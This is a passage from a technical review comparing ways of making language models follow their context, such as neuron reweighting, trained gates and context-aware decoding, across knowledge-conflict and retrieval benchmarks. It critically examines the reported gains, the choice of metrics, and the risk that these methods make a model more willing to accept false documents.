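The gates respond somewhat differently to the two cases. A simple classifier given only the multipliers from each layer could partly predict which source was right. It scored 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

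### Fixed and input-dependent gates

Li and colleagues tested the parts of SPARK on three of the six question sets. One variant used fixed gates, which give each layer a single learned multiplier for all inputs. Another used the usual gates, trained to reproduce reference answers without reinforcement learning. The first row averages the unedited models' scores on the same three sets.

| Version | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
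|---|---|---|
| Unedited model with documents | 59.94 | 78.31 |
| Fixed gates | 60.16 | 78.34 |
| Gates trained on reference answers | 65.16 | 78.95 |
| Reward for format only | 65.20 | 78.40 |
| Full SPARK | 69.11 | 79.21 |

Fixed gates barely helped at either size. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that control must adapt to the input. If they are right, this is a reason to doubt any method that multiplies part of a model by a constant, including reweighting context-aware neurons.

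That conclusion is too strong for this training data. The model should follow the document on half of the questions and ignore it on the rest, so a constant change that helps on one half is likely to hurt on the other. The best fixed multiplier may then be close to 1. *ParamMute* used a fixed multiplier of 0 and improved context recall by five points without training, but on a test where the document was always right. Fixed suppression can work if the documents are reliable, so the choice between fixed and adaptive control depends on how often they are.

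The fixed gates may also have been trained too little to change much. The optimiser that Li and colleagues used changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, 0.0001, at every update. With one update in each of the 150 training iterations, $b$ could move by only about 0.015, which would raise the multiplier from 1 to 1.0075. An input-dependent gate can move much further because it adds up thousands of small changes in $w$. The paper does not give the number of updates per iteration, but training the fixed gates for longer or at a higher learning rate would show whether they were undertrained.

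Formatting explains much of the gain on the small model. Training Qwen3-1.7B with the format reward alone, which ignores whether the answer is right, produced 57% of the full improvement. The unedited model sometimes returned an empty answer, so learning to put something in the required place raises its score. Formatting also seems to explain much of the gain for Llama-3.2-3B on another group of three question sets. SPARK raised exact matches from 61.5% to 68.2%, but a more lenient accuracy measure rose only from 77.0% to 77.6%. The model had probably already been giving many of the right answers in a form that exact matching rejected.

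## Testing on made-up conflicts

Shi and colleagues tested reweighting on three datasets in which each prompt supports an unusual or wrong answer. The model succeeds by giving that answer, so a high score means it followed the prompt, not that it was right.

### The three datasets

*MemoTrap* tests whether a model can give familiar sayings new endings. In one prompt, the model must write a quote that begins "Long absent, soon" and ends in "returned", though the saying usually ends in "forgotten".

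MemoTrap won a prize in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. It has 936 examples, and human checkers agreed with every label they saw, according to the contest's organisers (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). When models had to choose between the two endings, accuracy fell with size in most model families, and GPT-4 did worse than random guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more heavily on text memorised in training. Adding one worked example to the prompt may offset much of this. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that, with such an example, performance on the contest's tasks either stayed flat as models grew or fell and then recovered.

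Ying, Cao and colleagues (2023) built the other two datasets, *COSE_KRE* and *ECARE_KRE*, for *Intuitive or Dependent?*. They took multiple-choice commonsense questions, picked a wrong option for each, and told ChatGPT to write a short explanation supporting it, even if the explanation was not really correct. COSE_KRE has 1,221 questions and ECARE_KRE has 2,122.

One COSE_KRE question asks where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works. The options are a doctor, a bookstore, a market, a train station and a mortuary. According to the explanation, doctors' offices often provide magazines for waiting patients, so the target answer is "doctor". An ECARE_KRE question asks why the suicide rate rose after a financial crisis. The options are that the crisis left many people homeless and that "Time goes on". The explanation supports the second option on the grounds that the passage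 of time can bring financial crises, which affect mental health.

A reader could accept both explanations and still choose "bookstore" and homelessness. Four researchers rated samples of these texts for Ying and colleagues. They judged at least 65% of the common-sense explanations highly misleading, compared with over 95% of the collection's Wikipedia passages, in which ChatGPT had replaced the answer. COSE_KRE and ECARE_KRE therefore test whether a model follows a suggestion more than whether it can read an answer from a document.

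Ying and colleagues built the questions for nearly the opposite purpose. They counted it as a strength when a model kept its correct answer despite a misleading explanation, whereas Shi and colleagues count this as a failure. Counting it as a failure is reasonable for measuring how much the context influences a model, but a higher score also means that the model is easier to mislead.

### Accuracy and stubbornness

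*Accuracy* is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the answer the prompt supports. The *stubbornness rate* is the percentage on which it gives the original answer, which is the usual ending of the proverb or the option that was correct without the added explanation. On MemoTrap, the model writes a continuation, and a text-matching rule extracts the ending word. On the multiple-choice questions, the option with the highest probability counts as the answer.

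Accuracy and the stubbornness rate can add up to less than 100%, because a model can give an answer that matches neither the context nor its memory. A lower stubbornness rate therefore does not always mean that the model follows the context more often. ECARE_KRE questions have only two options, so the stubbornness rate there is 100% minus accuracy and adds no information.

The stubbornness rate also assumes that the model knew the original answer. Ying and colleagues checked this by first asking each question without an explanation. ChatGPT answered 74.2% of the COSE_KRE questions correctly, but Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, answered only 39.5%. For a model like Vicuna, most of these questions involve no conflict with a correct memory.

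Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by testing only questions that the model had already answered correctly without a document. They replaced the answer in the document with a false one and measured how often the model gave the original answer ($p_o$) and the substituted one ($p_s$). Their *memorization ratio* is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

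The memorization ratio excludes answers that match neither the original nor the substituted answer. If a model gives the original answer on 30% of questions, the substituted one on 30% and something else on the rest, its stubbornness rate is 30% but its memorization ratio is 50%.

### Context-aware decoding

The main rival method in these tests is *context-aware decoding* (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*. (Weijia Shi led that work, and Dan Shi led the work on reweighting.) CAD leaves the weights alone and changes how the model chooses each token. It runs the model twice, with and without the context, and combines the two sets of scores. If $z(y\mid c,q)$ is the score of token $y$ with the context and $z(y\mid q)$ is its score without, the new probabilities are

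$$\tilde p(y)=\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z(y\mid c,q)-\alpha\,z(y\mid q)\big]$$

Softmax converts scores into probabilities. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast, and $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary decoding. (It has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in integrated gradients.)

Suppose "China" scores 5 and "India" scores 4 with the document, and 6 and 1 without it. The model answers "China" even though the document raises the score of "India" by 3 and lowers that of "China" by 1. With $\alpha=1$, "China" gets $2\times5-6=4$ and "India" gets $2\times4-1=7$. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "India" rises from 27% to 95%.

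CAD and neuron scoring both compare a run of the model with the context to a run without it. CAD makes this comparison for every token of every answer, which roughly doubles the computation. Reweighting uses the comparison once to choose the neurons, then applies the same edit to every question.

Shi, Han and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ for knowledge conflicts and 0.5 for summarising news articles. CAD can do harm when there is no conflict. On ordinary questions with unaltered documents, it lowered the score of FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having been trained on that question set. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) criticises methods like CAD for not adapting to how much attention the context needs. Later methods, including AdaCAD and No-Worse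 Context-Aware Decoding, try to adapt. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), which presents a contrastive method, cites both as predecessors. The tests below use the 2023 version of CAD.

### Results on MemoTrap

The table gives accuracy on MemoTrap, with the stubbornness rate in brackets, both as percentages. The last column shows results for the reweighted model with CAD applied.

| Model | Unedited | CAD | Reweighting | Both |
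|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 23.2 (35.8) | 24.5 (22.0) | 24.7 (30.3) | 27.1 (17.3) |
| Amber (7B) | 25.0 (48.4) | 36.1 (35.0) | 41.2 (31.6) | 45.8 (25.6) |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5 (51.0) | 44.6 (32.8) | 56.1 (18.6) | 61.8 (12.8) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.3 (53.3) | 39.7 (36.0) | 47.8 (20.7) | 54.4 (16.8) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 27.1 (46.7) | 39.2 (23.2) | 52.2 (14.3) | 58.6 (9.4) |

Reweighting at most 16 neurons more than doubled the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, and it beat CAD by 5 to 13 points on the four larger models. In LLaMA-2-7B, stubbornness fell by 32.4 points and accuracy rose by 31.6, so the requested word replaced nearly all of the lost memorised endings. Stubbornness fell by the same amount in LLaMA-2-13B, but accuracy rose by only 25.2 points, because endings that were neither memorised nor requested replaced the rest.

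Gemma-2B gained only 1.5 points, or about seven questions, since the published percentages fit a test set of 469. Shi and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms all the baselines, but *inference-time intervention* did better on this model, reaching 26.0%. That method shifts the outputs of attention heads in a direction associated with true statements. It did worse than reweighting on the other four models, and one version of it reduced Gemma-2B and Amber to 0%.

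Small size alone does not explain Gemma-2B's result. In experiments by Shi, Han and colleagues, CAD raised the MemoTrap score of a GPT-Neo model with about 3 billion parameters from 22.5% to 47.3%. It also raised LLaMA-13B's score from 23.8% to 57.1%, a gain of 33 points, while LLaMA-2-13B gained only 12 points from CAD in the table above. These two gains are not directly comparable because the models, and possibly the scoring rules, differ. Still, CAD may be a stronger baseline on this task than the table suggests.

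Combining the methods worked better than either alone on every model, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that they are complementary. The algebra of CAD offers a simple reason. Suppose that reweighting changes a word's score by $d$ whether or not the context is present. CAD then computes

$$(1+\alpha)(z_{c}+d)-\alpha(z_{q}+d)=(1+\alpha)z_{c}-\alpha z_{q}+d$$

where $z_c$ and $z_q$ are the word's scores with and without the context. The change $d$ survives intact. Neurons that lower the score of any memorised ending would therefore add to CAD's benefit, even if they did not respond to the context at all.

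### Results on multiple-choice questions

For the other two datasets, Shi and colleagues used chat versions of four models. They also tried four rewordings of the prompt, two of which appear in the table. The "labelled" prompt tells the model to answer "based on the context" and labels the context, question and choices. The "opinion" prompt comes from Zhou and colleagues, who turn the document into a statement by a narrator called Bob and add "in Bob's opinion?" to the question. They reason that people can answer a factual question from memory, but have to read what Bob said to know his opinion. The table gives accuracy in percent.

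| Dataset and model | Unedited | Labelled prompt | Opinion prompt | CAD | Reweighting | CAD and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COSE_KRE** | | | | | | |
| Gemma-2B-it | 35.0 | 38.5 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 41.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 36.7 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 48.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 39.9 | 51.6 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 42.7 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 49.8 | 41.2 | 43.2 | 57.0 | 49.3 | 57.8 |
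| **ECARE_KRE** | | | | | | |
| Gemma-2B-it | 75.5 | 76.7 | 63.5 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 55.0 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 81.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 57.4 | 69.1 | 73.8 | 69.6 | 57.9 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 68.9 | 68.6 | 57.1 | 78.1 | 69.8 | 78.4 |

Reweighting helped LLaMA-2-7B-Chat substantially on both datasets, but it hardly changed the two models whose base versions had gained more than 25 points on MemoTrap. CAD alone beat reweighting alone in five of the eight comparisons. Combining the two methods worked best for three of the four models, but on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, adding reweighting to CAD slightly lowered accuracy on both datasets.

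The opinion prompt was the best method for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct by a wide margin. On COSE_KRE it added 20.3 points, compared with 2.8 from reweighting, and it required no access to the weights and no search for settings. But it is not dependable, because it lowered LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's score by 6.5 points on COSE_KRE and 11.8 on ECARE_KRE. Shi and colleagues fairly conclude that the best prompt varies with the model and the dataset, but the benefit of reweighting varies just as much on these questions.

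Zhou and colleagues had much more consistent results when the document stated the false answer directly. On altered passages from Natural Questions, the opinion prompt cut the memorization ratio of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from 44.6% to 16.4%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 35.2% to 11.0%. The same prompt did not raise LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on either dataset in the table. Asking for Bob's opinion probably helps less when his statement doesn't give the answer directly, as when it says only that doctors' offices have magazines.

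Reweighting worked differently in different models. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, COSE_KRE accuracy rose by 8.3 points, but stubbornness also rose slightly, from 23.4% to 24.9%. The gain therefore came from questions where the model had previously chosen a third option rather than its original answer. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, stubbornness fell by 10.2 points, but accuracy rose by only 2.8. When the model abandoned its original answer, it mostly switched to another wrong option that neither common sense nor the explanation supported.

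### Why the stronger chat models gained so little

Shi and colleagues suggest that the explanations caused the problem. ChatGPT wrote them, so they may contain inaccuracies, which could make it hard to identify the right neurons. Strengthening the wrong ones would lead the models to rely more on what they had memorised.

The results do not fit this account well. After reweighting on COSE_KRE, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct gave the original answer less often rather than more often. All four models read the same explanations, yet LLaMA-2-7B-Chat gained 8 and 21 points. An inaccurate explanation can also work for finding neurons, because the attribution score requires only that the text raise the probability of the target answer. CAD and the opinion prompt succeeded on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which shows that the explanations affected this model in a way that other methods could use.

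The wording of the question is a more likely cause. The standard prompt instructs the model to choose "the correct option" and then inserts the explanation with no instruction on how to use it. Choosing "bookstore" is a sensible response to that prompt, and a more capable model is more likely to have learned that it is correct. Telling LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to answer from the context, and labelling the context as such, raised its accuracy by 11.6 points on COSE_KRE and 11.7 on ECARE_KRE. Much of its apparent resistance to the context may therefore be a correct response to an ambiguous instruction. This explanation fits LLaMA-2-13B-Chat less well, because the labelled prompt lowered its accuracy on both datasets.

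### Erasing and strengthening neurons

If the chosen neurons process context, switching them off should make the model worse at following it. Shi and colleagues set the neurons' weights to zero and report a substantial drop in accuracy relative to the strengthened model. Erasing the neurons also removes the benefit of strengthening them, so some drop from that level is inevitable. A comparison with the unedited model would show whether the model normally relies on these neurons. If LLaMA-2-7B still scored about 24.5% on MemoTrap, its unedited score, with the neurons erased, they would be a useful place to intervene but would play little part in how the model normally uses its prompt. The paper's text gives no figures for this comparison.

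The random controls are more convincing. Strengthening or erasing random neurons left accuracy almost unchanged, so the gains don't come from multiplying a few arbitrary weights. The selection procedure finds neurons with an unusual effect on these tasks, though we can't tell from this control what that effect is.

### Following a document or following an instruction

MemoTrap produced the largest gains, but its "context" is an instruction. Shi, Han and colleagues say that when they apply CAD, they want models to focus on the instruction in MemoTrap and on the source document in their other tasks. For neuron scoring, the run without context contains only the start of the proverb, so any neuron that responds to a command to write a quote, or to a word in quotation marks, will change its activation when the context is added. If it also helps produce the requested word, it will score well. That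 word is always in the prompt, so the model only needs to copy it and avoid the usual ending.

The unedited FLAN-T5 XXL, which was trained to follow instructions, scored 82.0% on MemoTrap in experiments by Shi, Han and colleagues, far above any model in the reweighting tests. For this task, the reweighting tests by Shi and colleagues used base models, which have had no such training, and their edit may partly make up for that. Instruction training does not fully explain the difference, however, because McKenzie and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned with human feedback still did worse than chance.

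Reweighting could also work by suppressing memorised endings in general. To check, one could give the edited model "Long absent, soon" with no instruction and see whether it still writes "forgotten". If it does not, the edit has damaged the model's memory of the proverb instead of making it more attentive to the prompt. Shi and colleagues do not report this test or check whether the neurons respond to the quality of the context.

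The multiple-choice questions are closer to document use because their context is a piece of text about the subject. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's gain on ECARE_KRE, from 55.0% to 76.1%, is the best evidence that reweighting can help a model use such text. But 55.0% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. If the unedited model tended to favour one letter, an edit that only corrected this bias could also raise its score. Reporting accuracy separately for questions with target answers "A" and "B" would show whether this explains the gain.

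Neuron selection and tuning were also done separately for each dataset. The tuning and test questions were two halves of the same dataset, so they had the same format. A neuron that detects MemoTrap's fixed opening phrase would work as well on the test half as on the tuning half. Neurons that process context in general should also work on other tasks, but MemoTrap's neurons were not tested on COSE_KRE, nor were COSE_KRE's on MemoTrap. Even the lists of neurons are hard to compare, because one dataset was used with base models and the other mostly with chat models.

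Shi and colleagues give no error bars because they consider the improvements large enough not to need them. That is true of LLaMA-2-7B on MemoTrap, which gained about 148 of 469 questions, but not of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which gained about 17 of 611 on COSE_KRE and about five of 1,061 on ECARE_KRE. Repeating the random split between tuning and test questions would show how much such small differences vary.

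All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. Most of the newer models that Jeripity Venkata tested already follow a single false sentence almost every time, so there is less room for improvement on plain conflicts. The larger gains on MemoTrap are also weak evidence of how well the method works with retrieved documents. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a few synthetic datasets and leave retrieval-augmented generation to future work.

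## Testing on retrieved documents, including irrelevant and false ones

Shi and colleagues expected their method, IRCAN, to improve retrieval-augmented generation but did not test this. Each prompt in their experiments had a single short context that supported the target answer. A search system returns several documents, many of which do not contain the answer and some of which may be wrong. Two other groups later ran IRCAN on questions with documents and reached different conclusions. Both groups were presenting a rival method, so neither had much reason to get the best possible results from IRCAN.

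### Seven question sets with retrieved passages

Kim and Park compared IRCAN with SCoNE, their variant of it, which also requires a neuron's score to vary between examples. They gave the model the top five passages from the search system SPLADE-v3 and counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer. Both methods used the same 100 HotpotQA examples to find neurons, and each strengthened five with β = 7.

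The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct average in the last row. In plain RAG, the unedited model receives the same passages. ASQA contains ambiguous questions, PopQA contains questions about people and things of varying fame, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

| Question set | Plain RAG | CAD | IRCAN | SCoNE | PA-RAG |
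|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 62.81 | 64.12 | 64.65 | 66.44 | 68.06 |
| ASQA | 68.78 | 68.99 | 71.41 | 73.84 | 73.73 |
| SciQ | 54.10 | 48.50 | 54.00 | 57.10 | 56.80 |
| TriviaQA | 88.65 | 87.81 | 89.67 | 90.66 | 90.18 |
| HotpotQA | 46.55 | 46.77 | 50.11 | 52.27 | 50.41 |
| TruthfulQA | 4.90 | 3.55 | 5.51 | 6.36 | 3.79 |
| PopQA | 60.17 | 62.21 | 63.65 | 65.57 | 64.19 |
| **Average** | 55.14 | 54.56 | 57.00 | 58.89 | 58.17 |
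| **Average, Qwen** | 54.79 | 53.62 | 54.74 | 55.74 | 54.27 |

On Llama, IRCAN gained 1.9 points over plain RAG and SCoNE gained 3.8. SCoNE also scored slightly higher than PA-RAG, the fine-tuned model. The TruthfulQA scores are not very informative because the benchmark's reference answers are mostly whole sentences that few responses repeat word for word.

The choice of neurons matters on Llama, since strengthening five random neurons left accuracy about the same as with plain RAG in each of five trials.

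On Qwen, IRCAN made no difference and SCoNE gained about one point. But with the shorter or longer candidate lists that Kim and Park also tried, SCoNE's average on NQ, SciQ and HotpotQA fell just below that of plain RAG.

### Scores from a model judge

Checking whether a response contains the reference answer is a crude test. One question in the SPARK paper asks who was originally cast as Indiana Jones (Tom Selleck). The incorrect response "Harrison Ford, not Tom Selleck" would pass, and a correct response that misspelled his name would fail.

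Kim and Park therefore also had GPT-5-mini judge the Llama responses on three of the question sets. The table compares the average scores on those sets.

| Method | Contains the answer (%) | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 54.49 | 58.72 |
| CAD | 53.13 | 54.42 |
| PA-RAG | 58.42 | 56.22 |
| IRCAN | 56.25 | 60.10 |
| SCoNE | 58.60 | 60.33 |

SCoNE's lead over IRCAN shrinks from 2.35 points to 0.22. On SciQ, which has 1,000 questions, it falls from 31 questions to one, and on HotpotQA the judge prefers IRCAN. SCoNE's gain over plain RAG falls from 4.1 points to 1.6, while IRCAN keeps most of its smaller gain.

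Perhaps the edit makes the model copy the wording of the passages more closely. This would help a response match the reference answer even when the unedited model had already given the same answer in other words. Longer responses would also match more often, because they have more chances to include the right phrase. That may explain why PA-RAG, whose training rewards informative answers with citations, drops below plain RAG. Kim and Park do not report response lengths, which would help to test this.

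Model judges also make mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than the humans agreed with each other, partly because it rejected answers that contradicted its own knowledge. That bias should matter less here because the reference answers are meant to be true.

### A test in which IRCAN lowered scores

Li and colleagues used IRCAN as a baseline for SPARK, their method of putting a trained gate on every feed-forward layer. They tested two Qwen3 models on six question sets and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap.

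| Question set | Qwen3-1.7B, plain RAG | Qwen3-1.7B, IRCAN | Qwen3-8B, plain RAG | Qwen3-8B, IRCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.41 | 52.62 | 78.81 | 78.71 |
| SearchQA | 53.89 | 49.76 | 75.05 | 74.35 |
| NewsQA | 33.08 | 23.19 | 60.22 | 58.34 |
| NQ | 55.07 | 40.42 | 70.99 | 68.73 |
| TriviaQA | 62.53 | 50.91 | 81.07 | 81.19 |
| SQuAD | 68.15 | 53.64 | 84.32 | 83.52 |
| **Average** | 56.02 | 45.09 | 75.08 | 74.14 |

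IRCAN lowered the small model's score by 10.9 points and the score of the larger one, Qwen3-8B, by 0.9. Three other methods that did not fine-tune the model lowered Qwen3-8B's score by between 5.6 and 20.1 points. Either such methods often fail on this model, or the test did not suit them.

The two studies differ in almost every setting.

| Setting | Kim and Park | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
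| Documents | Five passages from a search system | Passages supplied with each question set |
| Mining set | 100 HotpotQA examples | Not reported |
| β and number of neurons | 7 and 5 | Not reported |
| Instruction | Extract relevant information from the documents | The background may be wrong, so judge whether to believe it |
| Metric | Response contains the answer | F1 on an answer inside tags |

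### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The results conflict less than the averages suggest. IRCAN helped Llama-3-8B, had no effect on Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. These models are similar in size, so the differences could be due to model family. Li and colleagues also tested SPARK on Llama models, but they didn't test IRCAN on them, so there is no direct check of this explanation. The large loss on Qwen3-1.7B most needs explaining.

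Formatting is a likely cause, since learning the required answer format also accounted for much of SPARK's gain on this model. If IRCAN made the model omit the answer tags more often, the model's score would fall even if it used the passage equally well. Missing tags would not count as errors under Kim and Park's metric.

F1 also penalises extra words. If the reference is "Tom Selleck" and the model writes "Tom Selleck was originally cast to play Indiana Jones", the response contains both required words but adds seven others, so it scores only 0.36. Kim and Park's scoring method would give it full marks. The choice of metric can also reverse a comparison. When Li and colleagues applied SPARK to Llama-3.2-3B, exact matches on NQ rose from 53.4% to 56.8%, while a more lenient accuracy measure fell from 66.9% to 65.1%.

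Poor tuning could also explain the loss. Shi and colleagues searched for the best β and number of neurons for each model and dataset. Li and colleagues do not report which values they used, and a β that suits an 8-billion-parameter model may disrupt a much smaller one. Kim and Park did not tune IRCAN for retrieved passages. They reused the β and number of neurons they had chosen for SCoNE.

The instruction that the background may be wrong is a less convincing explanation. It makes the model more willing to reject a passage, but the passages in the main test normally support the right answer, so strengthening the model's use of them should still have helped.

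To find the cause, one could run IRCAN on Qwen3-1.7B at several strengths, score the same responses with both metrics, and count how many lack a usable answer.

### Passages with and without the answer

An average over all questions doesn't show whether a method helps the model use good passages or ignore useless ones, so Kim and Park split the questions into those where at least one of the five passages contained the reference answer and those where none did. The totals imply that the answer was present for about 79% of the NQ questions, 70% of the SciQ questions and 55% of the HotpotQA questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

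| Passages and method | NQ | SciQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer present** | | | |
| Plain RAG | 78.04 | 73.61 | 72.75 |
| IRCAN | 80.44 | 73.75 | 76.88 |
| SCoNE | 82.00 | 78.03 | 79.53 |
| PA-RAG | 85.29 | 78.60 | 81.26 |
| **Answer absent** | | | |
| Plain RAG | 4.43 | 8.36 | 15.16 |
| IRCAN | 4.09 | 7.69 | 18.02 |
| SCoNE | 6.81 | 8.03 | 19.59 |
| PA-RAG | 2.04 | 5.69 | 13.43 |

When the answer was present, SCoNE improved on plain RAG by 4 to 7 points, and PA-RAG did even better. When the answer was absent, SCoNE had the highest accuracy on NQ and HotpotQA. Kim and Park interpret this result as robustness to irrelevant passages.

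The differences on NQ and SciQ are small. The NQ percentages are consistent with plain RAG answering 26 questions correctly and SCoNE answering 40, out of 587 questions whose passages didn't contain the answer. On SciQ, SCoNE answered one fewer question correctly than plain RAG.

On HotpotQA, about a third of SCoNE's total gain came from questions whose answer was in none of the passages. Using the passages more closely shouldn't help a model find an answer they don't contain, so the edit may also make the model more willing to answer from memory or to guess. The way the questions were split may explain part of the gain too. Some HotpotQA questions have the answer "yes", a word that Wikipedia passages rarely contain, so these questions would often count as having no answer even when the passages have enough information to answer them.

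Results can depend heavily on how researchers match answers to passages. Lee and colleagues made a similar split with the same model and search system, but plain RAG scored 20.43% on NQ questions whose answers were absent from the passages, nearly five times Kim and Park's figure. Judging from their totals, only about 71% of NQ questions had the answer in the passages, so they may have used a stricter match and put questions with differently worded answers in the "absent" group.

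Accuracy also does not distinguish giving a wrong answer from saying that the passages do not contain the answer. If SCoNE turns refusals into guesses, a few correct guesses will raise accuracy, but users will also get more false answers. Neither group reports how often the edited model declined to answer.

### Adding distractors

In another experiment, Kim and Park controlled the number of distractors. They took 1,000 HotpotQA questions, gave the model the two documents needed for each answer, and added up to eight distractors. They placed the useful documents first, last or in random positions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

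| Distractors | Plain RAG, useful first | SCoNE, useful first | Plain RAG, random order | SCoNE, random order | Plain RAG, useful last | SCoNE, useful last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 84.2 |
| 2 | 79.4 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 77.4 | 81.4 | 78.0 | 83.1 |
| 8 | 77.4 | 81.9 | 75.2 | 80.5 | 75.7 | 81.6 |

SCoNE lost less accuracy than plain RAG as distractors were added. With random positions, eight distractors lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for plain RAG and 3.7 points for SCoNE. SCoNE was already 3.2 points ahead with no distractors, and its lead with eight was between 4.5 and 5.9 points. More than half of that lead therefore comes from using good documents better, and only 1.3 to 2.7 points come from greater resistance to distractors.

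The test favours SCoNE in one respect, because SCoNE selects its neurons using HotpotQA prompts with two useful documents and eight distractors, the same mix as in the hardest condition. Kim and Park did not run IRCAN in this experiment, so we cannot tell from it whether their variability requirement improves resistance to distractors.

### Correct memories and unhelpful passages

An irrelevant passage can lower a model's score even when the model knows the answer. Li and colleagues tested this on questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly from memory. Over the six question sets, the unedited model's average F1 was 84.8 with a correct passage and 40.5 with a "wrong" one. Knowledgeable-R1 raised the "wrong"-passage average only to 41.3, while SPARK raised it to 52.0. SPARK improved the score on every set, for example from 48.5 to 62.8 on TriviaQA.

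As in SPARK's training data, most of these passages are probably unhelpful rather than false. Some support the right answer. In one example, the question is who was elected president of Mexico in 2000. The passage describes Fox's difficulties with Congress and the peaceful transfer of power that year, but does not give his full name, Vicente Fox. The unedited model answered "Felipe Calderón Hinojosa".

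Li and colleagues did not run IRCAN in this test, so its effect on correct memories is unknown. Their results show that an 8-billion-parameter model can already give an unhelpful passage too much weight. Strengthening its response to documents could make this worse.

### False documents

Neither group tested IRCAN or SCoNE on retrieved documents that state a false answer. Both methods would probably make the model accept more false answers from such documents, because the attribution score is higher for neurons that raise the probability of the answer the documents support. In Kim and Park's mining set, that answer is always correct, so the score cannot separate neurons that respond to true statements from neurons that respond to any clear statement. Requiring the score to vary between questions does not help, because none of the mining examples has a false target answer.

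After the edit, β is the same for every prompt. Suppose only two answers are possible and the document's answer scores 1 below the memorised one, so the model gives the document's answer 27% of the time. If strengthening the neurons raises that answer's score by 1.5, its probability rises to 62%, whether the document is right or wrong.

The multiple-choice tests by Shi and colleagues offer some direct evidence, because LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored higher there by choosing wrong options that the explanations supported. Those choices would be errors in a RAG system.

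Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, describe the general problem. They give a system one point for a correct answer, subtract one for a wrong answer, and give nothing if it declines. Let $\pi$ be the probability that an answer supplied by the context is right. If $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ are a fixed method's average scores on right and wrong contexts, its overall score is

$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S(1)+(1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

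The overall score therefore changes linearly with $\pi$, assuming nothing else changes between deployments. Suppose an edit gains 4 points when the context is right and loses 20 when it is wrong. The edit breaks even when five contexts in six are right and lowers the overall score when fewer are. Researchers have measured the gain for reweighting but not the loss, so we can't yet calculate its break-even point.

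Pham Van and Tran tested context-aware decoding and AdaCAD with both correct and false context. AdaCAD is a version of context-aware decoding that strengthens the contrast between predictions made with and without the context when those predictions differ more. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions with facts from a knowledge graph, then replaced the facts that led to the answer with false ones. With correct facts, AdaCAD scored 66.8, compared with 55.7 for ordinary decoding. The next table covers 267 cases where the model knew the answer but the context was wrong.

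| Method | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 19.9 |
| CAD | 47.9 |
| AdaCAD | 69.7 |

All three methods gave the right answer in only 11% to 13% of these cases. Most of the harm came from turning refusals into wrong answers, which an accuracy score like Kim and Park's would not detect. AdaCAD's adjustment did not help, because the size of the disagreement between the document and the model's memory does not indicate which one is right. Its average strength was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

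These results come from decoding methods, and reweighting a few neurons may do less damage. The neurons might also respond less to a false document than to a true one, although the scoring doesn't select for this.

### Neurons that favour a false context

In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for feed-forward neurons that help false information in a prompt influence the answer. Their prompts state a false scientific or historical rule, give several worked examples that follow it, and then ask a question about the real world. In Qwen3-4B, they searched the last 12 layers for neurons that became more active when the examples were added and directly pushed the output toward the false answer. The best candidates were in the last three layers.

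This search closely resembles the one for context-aware neurons, since both look for neurons that respond to added context and promote its answer. To test the candidates, the researchers reset each one's activation to its value without the examples. Resetting 50 candidates moved the score difference between the true and false answers by 0.069 towards the true one, while resetting random neurons had almost no effect. If these are the model's raw scores, this changes the odds by only about 7%. Neurons that promote a false context therefore exist, but these 50 account for little of its influence. The experiment does not show whether IRCAN would select the same neurons.

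Training had a clearer effect. Methods that teach a model to learn better from examples in its prompt lowered its rate of true answers by up to 15 percentage points. False rules in the prompt also mislead newer models. Among answers that matched either the true rule or the false one, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the true rule 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 14%. The prompts hinted that the false rule was wrong, for example by calling it a personal theory, but did not say so outright.

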